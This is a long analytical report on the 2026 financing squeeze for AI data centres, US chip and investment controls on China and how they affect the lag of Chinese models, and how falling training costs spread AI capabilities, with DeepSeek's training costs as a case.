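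SemiAnalysis cut its forecast for reasons including slower growth in the laboratories' revenue, tighter financing, and delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data centres, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). It still expected spending to rise by about 14 percent a year between 2027 and 2030. It attributed most of the reduction to lower prices and a smaller part to fewer chips. It expected memory to get cheaper and Nvidia to have to accept smaller profit margins. A dollar would then buy more computing power, and Nvidia's shareholders would bear part of the loss that would otherwise fall on the laboratories.

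In a second, gloomier revision in December, SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of the AI computing capacity that companies outside China will add in 2028 from 50.5 to 38 gigawatts, as reported in 金融界's *SemiAnalysis大幅下调2028年AI算力需求预测* (2026). It expected the corresponding capital spending to fall from $726 billion in 2027 to $590 billion in 2028. The two revisions seem to measure spending differently, so their totals aren't comparable, but the later one projects an actual decline. Even so, adding 38 gigawatts in one year would greatly increase the world's compute.

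So far there is no sign that the squeeze has delayed a frontier model. Reporters have described construction delays, low bond prices and reduced forecasts, but not a training run cancelled for lack of money. This is only weak evidence that frontier AI can do without the lenders, because the models of late 2026 came from chips paid for well before September. An effect on releases would probably appear in 2027 at the earliest, and would be hard to identify because laboratories also postpone models for technical and safety reasons and seldom publish their compute schedules.

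### Weak borrowers first

Neoclouds suffer first because they have to buy chips before earning anything from them and have no older business to pay the interest in a bad year. CoreWeave's revenue rose 168 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but it lost $1.27 per share. Gibson (2026), in *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure*, finds that neoclouds generally have record revenue growth but even more cash going out.

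The large cloud companies, by contrast, are largely insensitive to higher interest rates, according to Morgan Stanley. The bank says the typical one has an AA- credit rating, and that as a group they hold $1.32 in cash for every dollar they owe. They can also borrow abroad if American investors hesitate. In September, when no AI borrower sold an investment-grade bond in the United States, Amazon raised £4.25 billion.

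Having a rich tenant only partly protected a data centre. The table shows how far bonds had fallen by mid-October, using prices 赵 reports.

| Bond | Company using or renting the site | Price for each $100 owed |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's own bonds | CoreWeave | Below $80 |
| AI campus in Michigan | Oracle | $87 |
| Project Excalibur, Georgia | Microsoft | Below $88 |
| Hyperion | Meta | About $92 |
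| Hut 8's project in Texas | Nvidia | About $92 |

Until a data centre is finished, its lenders depend on permits, electricity and contractors, even when the tenant is Microsoft and nobody seriously doubts it can pay the rent. Morgan Stanley attributes most of the swings in data-centre bonds to this construction risk. General interest rates had also risen, which lowers the price of existing bonds. A finished data centre with a tenant carries less construction risk, so the squeeze mainly threatens compute that hasn't been built yet.

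S&P considers Meta the weakest of the rich companies because its rivals rent out computing power, while Meta has fewer ways to earn money from its data centres. S&P still expects Meta's capital spending to rise from $140 billion in 2026 to more than $225 billion in 2027 and $252 billion in 2028. Over those three years, it expects Meta to spend $132 billion more than its operations bring in. Meta disagreed with S&P and announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares, which would cover about 70 percent of that gap.

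Analysts disagree widely about how much the biggest companies will spend. TrendForce, a market research firm, has raised its forecast for nine large American and Chinese cloud companies and now expects their capital spending to grow by 60 percent in 2027, to more than $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Bloomberg Intelligence's cut to its neocloud forecast averages about $129 billion a year, less than a tenth of that. If TrendForce is roughly right, the squeeze will shift data-centre construction towards the richest companies without reducing the total by much. A real slowdown could still come in 2028, when Bloomberg Intelligence expects the combined growth of cloud companies and neoclouds to fall to less than 10 percent, from about 40 percent in 2027.

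### Money from customers and new backers

Anthropic's revenue already covers its compute bill, and it grew by nearly 50 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026. Mills writes that the company's free cash flow turned positive in the third quarter, while Ma dates the positive cash flow to the first half of the year. They may be using different measures, since free cash flow is what remains after capital spending, but by either account the company was bringing in more than it spent before the worst of the squeeze.

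That protects the current level of spending better than it protects growth in spending. Josh You estimates that Anthropic's compute bill grows about fourfold each year. Another fourfold increase would bring it to $40 billion a quarter by late 2027, more than twice the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

Revenue across the industry is still rising, but more slowly. SemiAnalysis calculates that the laboratories added $35 billion in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of their current subscriptions and contracts) in the second quarter of 2026 and $33 billion in the third. It thinks they may add only $20 to $25 billion in the fourth. It argues that the market for AI programming tools is becoming saturated, that falling prices offset rising use, and that better models no longer reliably bring in more money. The last point should worry investors most, because the case for ever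 larger training runs depends on better models earning more.

Customers still wanted to rent chips. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November, "We are largely sold out through 2027" (Thoelcke, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, 2026). The company had $132.5 billion of orders still to fulfil, and its shares rose by about 31 percent in the week of its results. Oracle kept 97.9 percent of its AI chips in use and renewed expiring contracts at prices 20 percent higher. Both companies benefit when chips seem scarce, but rising rents for old chips are harder to explain without real demand.

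On the day Bloomberg Intelligence's lower forecast for AI capital spending sent neocloud shares down, CoreWeave announced that the trading firm Jane Street would invest another $3 billion, according to 中财网's *AI资本支出预期大幅下调 新云股集体承压* (2026). Jane Street had already invested $1 billion in April, and Nvidia had invested $2 billion earlier in the year. CoreWeave doesn't have to repay shareholders, so this money is safer for it than another loan. But $3 billion is small compared with its debts of more than $35 billion, and can't replace the bond market for long.

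Laboratories also support the neoclouds. In 2026 Anthropic committed about $45 billion to the neocloud Nscale and $35 billion to another, Lambda. A neocloud can show a bank such a contract as evidence of future income, so Anthropic's customers indirectly help it borrow.

But some of this support comes from within the industry. Nvidia invests in CoreWeave, CoreWeave buys Nvidia's chips, and laboratories promise to rent them with revenue they haven't earned yet. The Bank for International Settlements has warned that AI customers and suppliers finance each other to a considerable extent. If the laboratories' revenue were far below expectations, Nvidia's sales would fall, and the neoclouds' contracts and the collateral behind their loans would lose value at the same time. Jane Street's money is less exposed to this risk because its main business is outside the industry.

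### Would a crash stop progress?

A crash would do the most damage to growth in compute. Frontier laboratories have improved their models partly by using several times more compute each year, paid for by investors who expected their money to multiply. After a crash, the laboratories might keep all their chips but lose the annual increase. They would also find it harder to hire, because many AI researchers receive part of their pay in shares, which are worth less when valuations fall. Forecasters have modelled how much slower growth in compute would delay progress, and their estimates vary.

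A crash could also hurt AI companies' customers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, estimates that investment in AI will peak at 3.6 percent of US economic output, compared with 2.2 percent for the railways. If construction on that scale stopped suddenly, other companies would lose sales and might cancel AI subscriptions to save money. Anthropic's positive cash flow would then be less secure than it looks today. Ioannis Antonoglou, a co-founder of Reflection AI, thinks businesses may need "a decade or two decades" to reorganise around AI, but lenders who finance chips over five years need to be repaid sooner.

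However, a data centre still exists after its owner goes bankrupt. Creditors who took over a failed neocloud's chips would want to rent them out or sell them, perhaps cheaply. Engineers would still know how to train models, and better-funded companies could hire those who lost their jobs. When the start-ups that sold expert systems in the 1980s failed, useful parts of their technology survived. A government might also step in, though replacing even one leading laboratory's spending on compute would take tens of billions of dollars a year. Parekh expects construction to continue, "just slower".

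The effect of a financing squeeze depends largely on whether customers withdraw as well as lenders. If only lenders stop, demand stays high and few new chips arrive, so chip rents rise. Neoclouds with working data centres then earn more, which helps them repay their debts and borrow again, while laboratories with fixed budgets get less compute. This fits most of what happened in the autumn of 2026. If customers stop too, rents fall and neoclouds fail, but a company that still has cash, such as Google or perhaps Anthropic, can rent their chips at a discount. Frontier progress could then continue with fewer companies. It would stop altogether only if the survivors also decided that better models weren't worth the money.

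Some people expect scarcity to make AI more efficient. Customers provide a little evidence for this, since companies that adopted AI early are turning to open-weight models that need less compute. That saves them money when they use AI, but it doesn't show that laboratories would discover better training methods. A laboratory short of compute has more reason to look for such methods but fewer chips to test them on.

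### Who could cut the money on purpose

Nobody planned the squeeze, and no single funder could cause one. When JPMorgan tightened its lending, borrowers could try other banks, private funds, bond buyers or shareholders. Lenders who agreed to refuse AI companies might face antitrust claims, and each would be tempted to break the agreement, since CoreWeave's risky bonds offered 15 percent a year.

Financial regulators could make banks set aside more of their own money against data-centre loans. This would hurt the neoclouds, but it wouldn't apply to a trading firm like Jane Street, which isn't a bank, and Google and Microsoft barely need bank loans. A central bank could raise interest rates to make all borrowing more expensive, but this would harm house buyers and ordinary businesses long before it stopped Microsoft.

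The boards of the largest cloud companies have more direct control, because they decide how much of the companies' profits goes into chips. Shareholders can press the boards by selling, as they did with Alphabet, but Meta plans to increase its spending anyway, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes there. Nvidia could refuse to sell to certain buyers or to invest in them, but it would lose revenue, some of it probably to Google and Broadcom, which make competing chips.

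Governments can restrict data-centre construction as well as financing. New York and Texas have placed strict limits on new projects, and Bloomberg Intelligence's lower forecasts for Microsoft and Amazon partly reflect a push for tighter control of construction after the November elections. The $18 billion of loans in New Mexico lost value because local opposition had delayed permits for the project's power supply. Unlike interest rates, such limits affect rich and poor builders alike. But they leave existing data centres running and make them more valuable, as Tom Murphy, an investment manager at Columbia Threadneedle, pointed out in October.

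## US chip and investment controls on China, 2022–2026

The US government has withheld advanced AI chips from Chinese companies since October 2022. Those companies employ skilled researchers who read the same papers as everyone else and publish many of their own. The controls are therefore the largest real-world test so far of what happens when developers who know the methods can't buy the best hardware. The test is imperfect because the government has changed the rules several times, sometimes loosening them, and Chinese laboratories have always had some American chips.

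### Chip rules from 2022 to 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the Commerce Department, decides which chips exporters need a licence to sell abroad. Its main measure of a chip is called total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits (binary digits), so multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits makes different chips easier to compare. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992 (312 × 16). Its successor, the H100, scores about 15,800.

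The first rule, in October 2022, covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips. The Bureau would normally refuse licences to sell them to China, which blocked the A100 and the H100. Fast data exchange matters in training because thousands of chips have to share their results continually. The same rule restricted sales of equipment for making advanced chips and stopped Americans from helping Chinese factories produce such chips.

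Nvidia then designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the blocked chips but exchanged data more slowly. Nvidia could legally sell them for about a year. DeepSeek reported that it used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the base of the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025.

In October 2023 a second rule blocked the A800 and H800 too by dropping the data-exchange condition. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had only about 15 percent of the H100's peak speed but faster memory. This made it poor for training but good for running finished models for customers, which depends heavily on memory speed.

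Washington also tried to stop China from making its own chips. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security placed controls on more kinds of chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip. Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, needs this memory for its AI chips, and the factories that make its processors need the equipment.

### Loosening in 2025 and 2026

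A week before it left office, the Biden administration issued its widest chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule). The rule set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and, for the first time, controlled the weights of some closed AI models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

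In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which froze orders from Chinese companies. In July Nvidia announced that it would receive licences to resume sales. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had personally lobbied President Trump and warned that the company would lose $5.5 billion, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025).

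The Bureau of Industry and Security loosened the controls most in January 2026, with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The Bureau would consider applications to sell China the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and almost seven times as fast as the H20. The rule capped shipments of each product to China at half the volume American customers received, and it required buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users.

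The relaxed rule allowed chip sales to China of up to half of American sales, but China probably received far fewer than that. By the time Huang won this concession, the Chinese government was encouraging companies to buy domestic chips instead, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Huang said that Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls, and in May 2025 he put its share at 50 percent.

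### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

Until late 2026, Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites reporting by The Information that rented Nvidia chips were crucial to developing Kimi K3, a leading model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Commerce Department was already working on a rule against such rentals, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*. It released the rule in mid-November, during a scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Megaspeed is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, according to McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

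The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It took effect on 19 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains its two main parts. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States. They also need one to send the chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

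"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance at one data centre, or across several linked to work as one. That is about 750 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Running at 25 percent of peak speed, 750 H100s would need about nine months to match the computation used to train Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's leading model of late 2025, and 85 years to match Grok 4's. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to test ideas and train modest models without the data centre needing a licence, but not enough to compete at the frontier.

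The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. Data centres that provided significant compute to Chinese companies before 19 November have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Morrison Foerster considers some of the Bureau's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable. The Bureau is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January. When it issued the rule, it also formally cancelled most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

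If Chinese tenants have to leave these data centres, other customers can rent the chips. Asian operators have begun to approach American clients, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The hourly rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip also fell 7 percent, from $7.72 to $7.19, in the weeks after the end of October. Rental prices move for many reasons, but if Chinese demand keeps falling, American laboratories could get cheaper compute.

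### Limits on American investment

Washington has also restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies. President Biden ordered the restrictions in August 2023, the Treasury completed the rule in October 2024, and it took effect in January 2025. The rule prohibits Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance purposes, or that train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. For models trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, investors only have to notify the Treasury. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025.

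Many well-known Chinese models of 2025 were below the higher threshold. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3 took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, Kimi K2 Thinking 4.2 × 10^24, and Z.ai's GLM-4.6 4.4 × 10^24. A speculative estimate puts Alibaba's Qwen3-Max above the threshold, at 1.5 × 10^25. Americans could therefore still have legally bought stakes in several leading Chinese laboratories, but many had left because of the political risk. Sequoia Capital, a prominent Silicon Valley venture firm, announced in June 2023 that it would separate from its Chinese business.

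Chinese laboratories found most of the money they needed at home. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early research. Alibaba led a funding round of about $1 billion for Moonshot in early 2024. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, took money from several Chinese cities' investment funds. In January 2026 Z.ai and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong, raising more than $500 million each. The US investment ban doesn't cover shares that trade on a stock exchange, so Americans can now own part of both companies.

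The biggest sums come from the profits of large technology companies. In the third quarter of 2026, Tencent's capital spending was $12.2 billion, more than six times the figure a year earlier and more than its net profit of $9.8 billion, while Alibaba spent $7.5 billion (Ganglani 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Together the two companies spent roughly a ninth of what the large American cloud companies planned to spend on AI in an average quarter of 2026.

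That is a big difference, but the investment limits probably explain little of it. Venture capital would not have paid for data centres on this scale, and neither Tencent nor Alibaba needs it. Lin Junyang of Alibaba's Qwen team cited compute when he described the disadvantages of Chinese laboratories in January 2026. American investors also brought contacts and advice, which small start-ups may have missed more than the money.

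### How much hardware China obtained

The table compares the main known sources of chips to worldwide sales. The volumes come from Blablová and Rahman, except in the last row. The right-hand column converts them to H100 equivalents by peak speed. This overstates the value of chips with weak software or slow connections and understates the H20's value for running models.

| Source | Number of chips | H100 equivalents |
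|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips sold legally to China, 2024 | About 1 million, mostly H20s and H800s | 150,000 if all were H20s, more with H800s |
| Smuggled high-performance Nvidia chips | Tens of thousands | Tens of thousands |
| Huawei's Ascend 910B, 2024 | 200,000 | 76,000 |
| Huawei's target for 2025 | 400,000 | 150,000 to 300,000 |
| Processors TSMC made that probably reached Huawei | More than 2 million | Up to about 760,000 |
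| AI chips sold worldwide, 2025 | | About 13 million |

In 2024, two years into the controls, Nvidia still legally delivered five times as many chips to China as Huawei made. The largest breach involved TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. After the controls began, it manufactured over 2 million processors of the type Huawei uses in its Ascend 910B AI chip. TSMC says it complied with the rules, and it stopped the shipments and reported the matter to the authorities. The number of processors Huawei could use may be much lower, because it also needs high-bandwidth memory to turn them into working AI chips.

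More recent estimates of leakage are in dollars. Trade data analyzed by Epoch AI suggest that smugglers had brought about $3 billion of chips into China (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The Information links one set of business ties to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary, puts the value of restricted chips now in Chinese hands at $10 billion. These totals may overlap, so adding them could count some chips twice. Huang told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws.

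At the original price of $44,000 each, $10 billion would buy about 227,000 H100s, or around 1 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. A laboratory with all of them in one place could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 15 weeks, so leakage that looks trivial on a world scale can matter a lot to a single developer. But the chips are probably spread among many owners.

Huawei has been limited mainly by what its suppliers can produce. Its main manufacturer, the Chinese company SMIC, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon and come almost entirely from the Dutch company ASML. When SMIC and TSMC use comparable technology, fewer than half of SMIC's chips work, compared with about 90 percent of TSMC's, according to Blablová and Rahman. Each working SMIC chip therefore costs more, and the state has to subsidise production.

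Software is another obstacle. Engineers have spent more than fifteen years improving CUDA, the programming system for Nvidia's chips, while developers complain that Huawei's equivalent crashes often and is poorly documented. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that more than 90 percent were trained on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips appeared in January 2024, from the company iFLYTEK.

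Huawei's chips can still help with training indirectly. Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to run their finished models for customers on Huawei chips so they could keep their Nvidia chips for training and research. Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said in November 2026 that the company could run its models on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips.

### Measuring the lag

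Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. Epoch AI compared the models' scores on its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmark tests into one scale.

Averaging the test results would not work, because no model takes every test and some tests are harder than others. The index instead estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, using a curve of this kind:

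expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

Here s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. Models that have taken several benchmarks link them together, so a new model can be placed on the scale after taking only some of the tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150.

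The lag is the time between the release of a leading American model and the release of a Chinese model that scores at least as high. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.0 in March 2025, and a Qwen3 reasoning model from Alibaba scored 145.3 in July, a lag of four months. OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8 in April 2025. Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, released between September and December, all scored about 145, so none had matched o3 after seven months.

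These scores have wide margins of error. DeepSeek-V3.2's plausible range is 141 to 147 points, about three points either way. The best American models gained a little over one point a month between GPT-5's release in August 2025 and October 2026, so a three-point error shifts the estimated lag by nearly three months. A change in the lag from seven months to six could easily be measurement error.

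In October 2026, the best open-weight model scored about the same on cybersecurity as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to later work from Epoch AI (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so this is consistent with the older average, but it compares open models with closed ones rather than China with the United States.

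Other analysts report a much smaller gap because they measure it as a percentage of test scores. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's calculation that Chinese models were 9 percent behind in May 2026 and 6 percent behind in June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. One Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, led a global ranking for programming tasks. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent by October, the lowest on record.

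The percentage gap between American and Chinese scores can shrink while the lag in months stays the same. Suppose American models score 40, 80 and 95 out of 100 on a test at seven-month intervals, and Chinese models reach each score seven months later. The Chinese score is 50 percent lower than the American one at the second date and 16 percent lower at the third. The gap shrinks because the leading models have little room left to improve on the test. The recent narrowing may be partly real and partly due to this effect.

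The true lag may also be longer than seven months. Comparisons by release date omit the models that leading American companies use internally, which are stronger than the ones they sell. Developers can also prepare a model for well-known tests, which makes it look better than it is at ordinary work. If a Chinese laboratory trained its model partly on an American model's answers, the measured lag reflects access to that model as well as the laboratory's own abilities.

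### Delays since the November rule

Within two weeks of the new rule, reporters described delays at several Chinese companies. The table separates past events and companies' public statements from predictions by analysts or unnamed insiders.

| Company | Already happened or announced | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 missed its planned November release, according to insiders | Release at the end of 2026, or in early 2027 or later because of the new rule |
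| Moonshot | Nothing announced | Twelve months or more between major models instead of six, if it loses all overseas compute |
| Tencent | The next Hunyuan model will take longer to train | No date given |
| Alibaba | Slower cloud growth until a recovery by 2028 | "Too early" to say for its Qwen models |

Z.ai's missed date for GLM-5.5 is the clearest delay. The model was already late when the November rule took effect, so the rule can't have caused much of the delay, though it may lengthen it. An insider told Reuters that the model was late partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many parameters (adjustable weights) as GLM-5.5 should have. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform as well as models around three or four times its size.

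The twelve-month forecast for Moonshot is conditional and comes from people familiar with the company. KIberblick calculates that Kimi K4 would then appear in mid-2027. A longer interval between releases also increases the company's average lag, because a model falls further behind as it ages. If each Moonshot model is seven months behind the frontier at release, the company's best model is on average ten months behind with a six-month release cycle and 13 months behind with a twelve-month cycle.

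Tencent is the only one of the four to have publicly confirmed a longer wait for a model. Its president, Martin Lau, said the restrictions affected both the chips Tencent rented and those it owned, according to 钛媒体's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026). "It sets everyone back in China," Lau said. 凤凰网's *腾讯：受芯片限制，下一代模型训练需更长时间* (2026) reports that Tencent had released a major version of Hunyuan about every two months in 2026. Even after a noticeable slowdown, Tencent could still release models more often than Moonshot.

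Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expected cloud growth of 30 to 45 percent before a return to 50 percent or more by 2028. He said that Alibaba's own chips could already support training very large models, but that production would increase substantially only in 2027 or 2028. Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research attributed the delays and slower cloud growth to the chip controls, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, writes that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. That would be a modest increase if Epoch AI's average lag of seven months still holds.

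This evidence is early. Companies still have several weeks to apply for licences, and the Bureau could grant some. Executives may also find it convenient to blame American policy for a late product.

### How much the controls slowed China

Supporters of the controls can cite Chinese executives and engineers, including Lin, Lau and the people around Moonshot, who all say that a shortage of compute limits training. Shaoyu Yuan of New York University told the Associated Press that controlling hardware had been effective in slowing Chinese companies (Chan 2026, *The Nvidia scandal is heightening America's AI rivalry with China*). No Chinese model has led Epoch AI's index since 2023, even though China has excellent researchers and two of the world's richest technology companies.

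It is unclear how much of the lag the controls caused. Epoch AI's series starts after the first rule, so there is no earlier period to compare it with, and no similar country faced the same competition without the controls. American laboratories also had a head start, more money and easier access to customers who pay well, so some lag would probably have existed anyway.

Critics argue that the controls leaked too much to be worthwhile. Nvidia sold China chips that fell just below each limit, laboratories rented better chips abroad, and smugglers supplied more. As a result, a group of Chinese companies stayed within months of the frontier with much smaller training runs. Kimi K2 Thinking came within three points of Grok 4 about four months later, using less than 1 percent of Grok 4's training compute. But Grok 4 used an unusually large amount of compute, and later developers can copy ideas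 that the leaders had to discover.

Both sides have to accept that chips matter. If Chinese laboratories could do as well without American hardware, they would have had no reason to rent it, and losing it would not double the time between Moonshot's models. The leakage therefore explains why the controls had a limited effect up to 2026, but it isn't evidence that stricter controls, which have existed only since November, would fail.

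The stronger criticism is that the controls help Chinese chipmakers in the longer term. These companies used to compete with Nvidia for customers who preferred its products, and the controls left them with far less competition. Huang now calls them "giants". Lau expects the rules to speed up the development of Chinese chips, and experts cited in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) also think the rules strengthen the government's motive to replace American suppliers. However, Beijing had named hardware as a weakness in its 2017 AI plan, five years before the first rule, so it would have subsidised the industry anyway, though perhaps Chinese chipmakers would have had fewer willing customers.

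How long the shortage lasts depends on how fast domestic production grows. Wu's dates imply one or two difficult years for Alibaba. Blablová and Rahman were less optimistic in July 2025, when they expected China to remain at least one generation behind in hardware and at a substantial disadvantage for the rest of the decade. Even Huawei's target for 2025 was only 1 to 2 percent of the computing power sold worldwide that year. Chinese laboratories can train good models with that, but to match American training runs they would have to concentrate the chips in a few companies, and dozens now compete for them.

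## How known techniques reach cheaper builders

Laboratories outside China also follow the leaders on less money. When only one rich company can afford a capability, smaller companies can usually afford it within a year or two, and universities and hobbyists can later. Researchers call this spread diffusion. If diffusion is fast, a cutoff that stopped only the leading laboratories would delay new capabilities but wouldn't keep existing ones scarce.

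### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat training as two conversions. Money buys operations on chips, and those operations produce performance, meaning something directly measurable, such as how well a language model predicts text:

operations = f_h(money)

performance = f_a(operations) = f_a(f_h(money))

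Cheaper or faster chips and better methods lower the price of a given level of performance, so more people can afford it. This is called the access effect. They also raise the performance that a given sum can buy, which is called the performance effect.

Imagine a leading laboratory, a mid-sized company and a university group, each with a constant budget. As efficiency improves, the laboratory reaches a new capability first. The company reaches it after further improvements, and the university group eventually does too. By then the laboratory has reached a better one, because the same improvements let its larger budget buy more.

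Pilz and colleagues give two examples of falling costs. Training a program to classify photographs with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 each year. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of compute in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the price, which means the price fell by a factor of 3.2 each year.

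Now suppose a laboratory achieves a new result with a $500 million training run. If methods improve 3 times a year and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power each year, the cost falls by a factor of 3.9 a year:

cost after t years = $500 million ÷ 3.9^t

The table repeats the calculation with slower improvement in methods and with none.

| Yearly improvement in methods | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time until it costs $5 million |
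|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $128 million | $33 million | $8 million | 3.4 years |
| 1.5 times | $256 million | $131 million | $67 million | 6.9 years |
| None | $385 million | $296 million | $228 million | 17.6 years |

Most of the fall in the first row comes from better methods. A cut in money or chips would therefore keep the result expensive for many years if it also stopped research on methods, but not otherwise.

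These prices are for a single training run by someone who already knows the best methods. The leading laboratories now keep many of those methods secret. The prices also leave out salaries, data, failed experiments and the cost of serving customers. If final runs took the same share of research compute as at MiniMax and Z.ai, a $33 million run would need a research budget of $145 million to $270 million. Some methods also save less compute in small runs than in large ones, and chips don't get cheaper every year. Chip rents rose in 2026.

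Assuming constant budgets is also unrealistic. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest developers, so the leaders pulled further ahead while older capabilities spread. A spending freeze would end that advantage but not the performance effect. In the first row, a laboratory with a frozen budget would still have 3.9 times as much effective compute a year later.

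If the leader stopped, a follower with a tenth of its budget would match its last result after about 20 months at the faster rate, or three and a half years at the slower one. If the follower also tripled its spending each year, it would catch up in 11 months at the faster rate. Most measured lags are shorter than that, so followers have probably saved compute in other ways too.

Some capabilities also have a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can hardly do better and everyone else catches up. Other useful models never needed much compute. The first version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a thousandth as much as GPT-3. Cutting off money or chips would do little to contain either kind of system.

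### What DeepSeek's training cost covers

DeepSeek said training V3, its general-purpose model, cost $5.6 million. Building the reasoning model R1 from V3 cost another $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2023 that training the company's foundational model had cost "much more" than $100 million, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Investors around the world sold technology shares in January 2025 because they feared cheap models would threaten the leading AI companies and Nvidia.

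The $5.6 million figure for V3 is believable as the price of renting chips for one training run. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys 2.8 million hours on Nvidia's H800, or about eight weeks on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek says it used. Epoch AI's estimate of the run's size implies the chips ran at about a third of their peak speed, which is good but realistic.

R1's $294,000 cost is also for chip time. The final run took 80 hours on 512 H800s, after preparatory experiments on older chips, according to Particle.news' *Nature Publishes DeepSeek R1 Paper, Detailing $294,000 Training and H800 Cluster*. At $2 per chip per hour, that run would cost about $82,000, so most of the money probably went to earlier steps.

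Neither figure includes salaries or the research that led to the final design. If V3's final run took the same share of research compute as final runs did at MiniMax and Z.ai, DeepSeek spent $25 million to $46 million on research compute in all. American security agencies object that the $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data that they accuse DeepSeek of extracting from American models.

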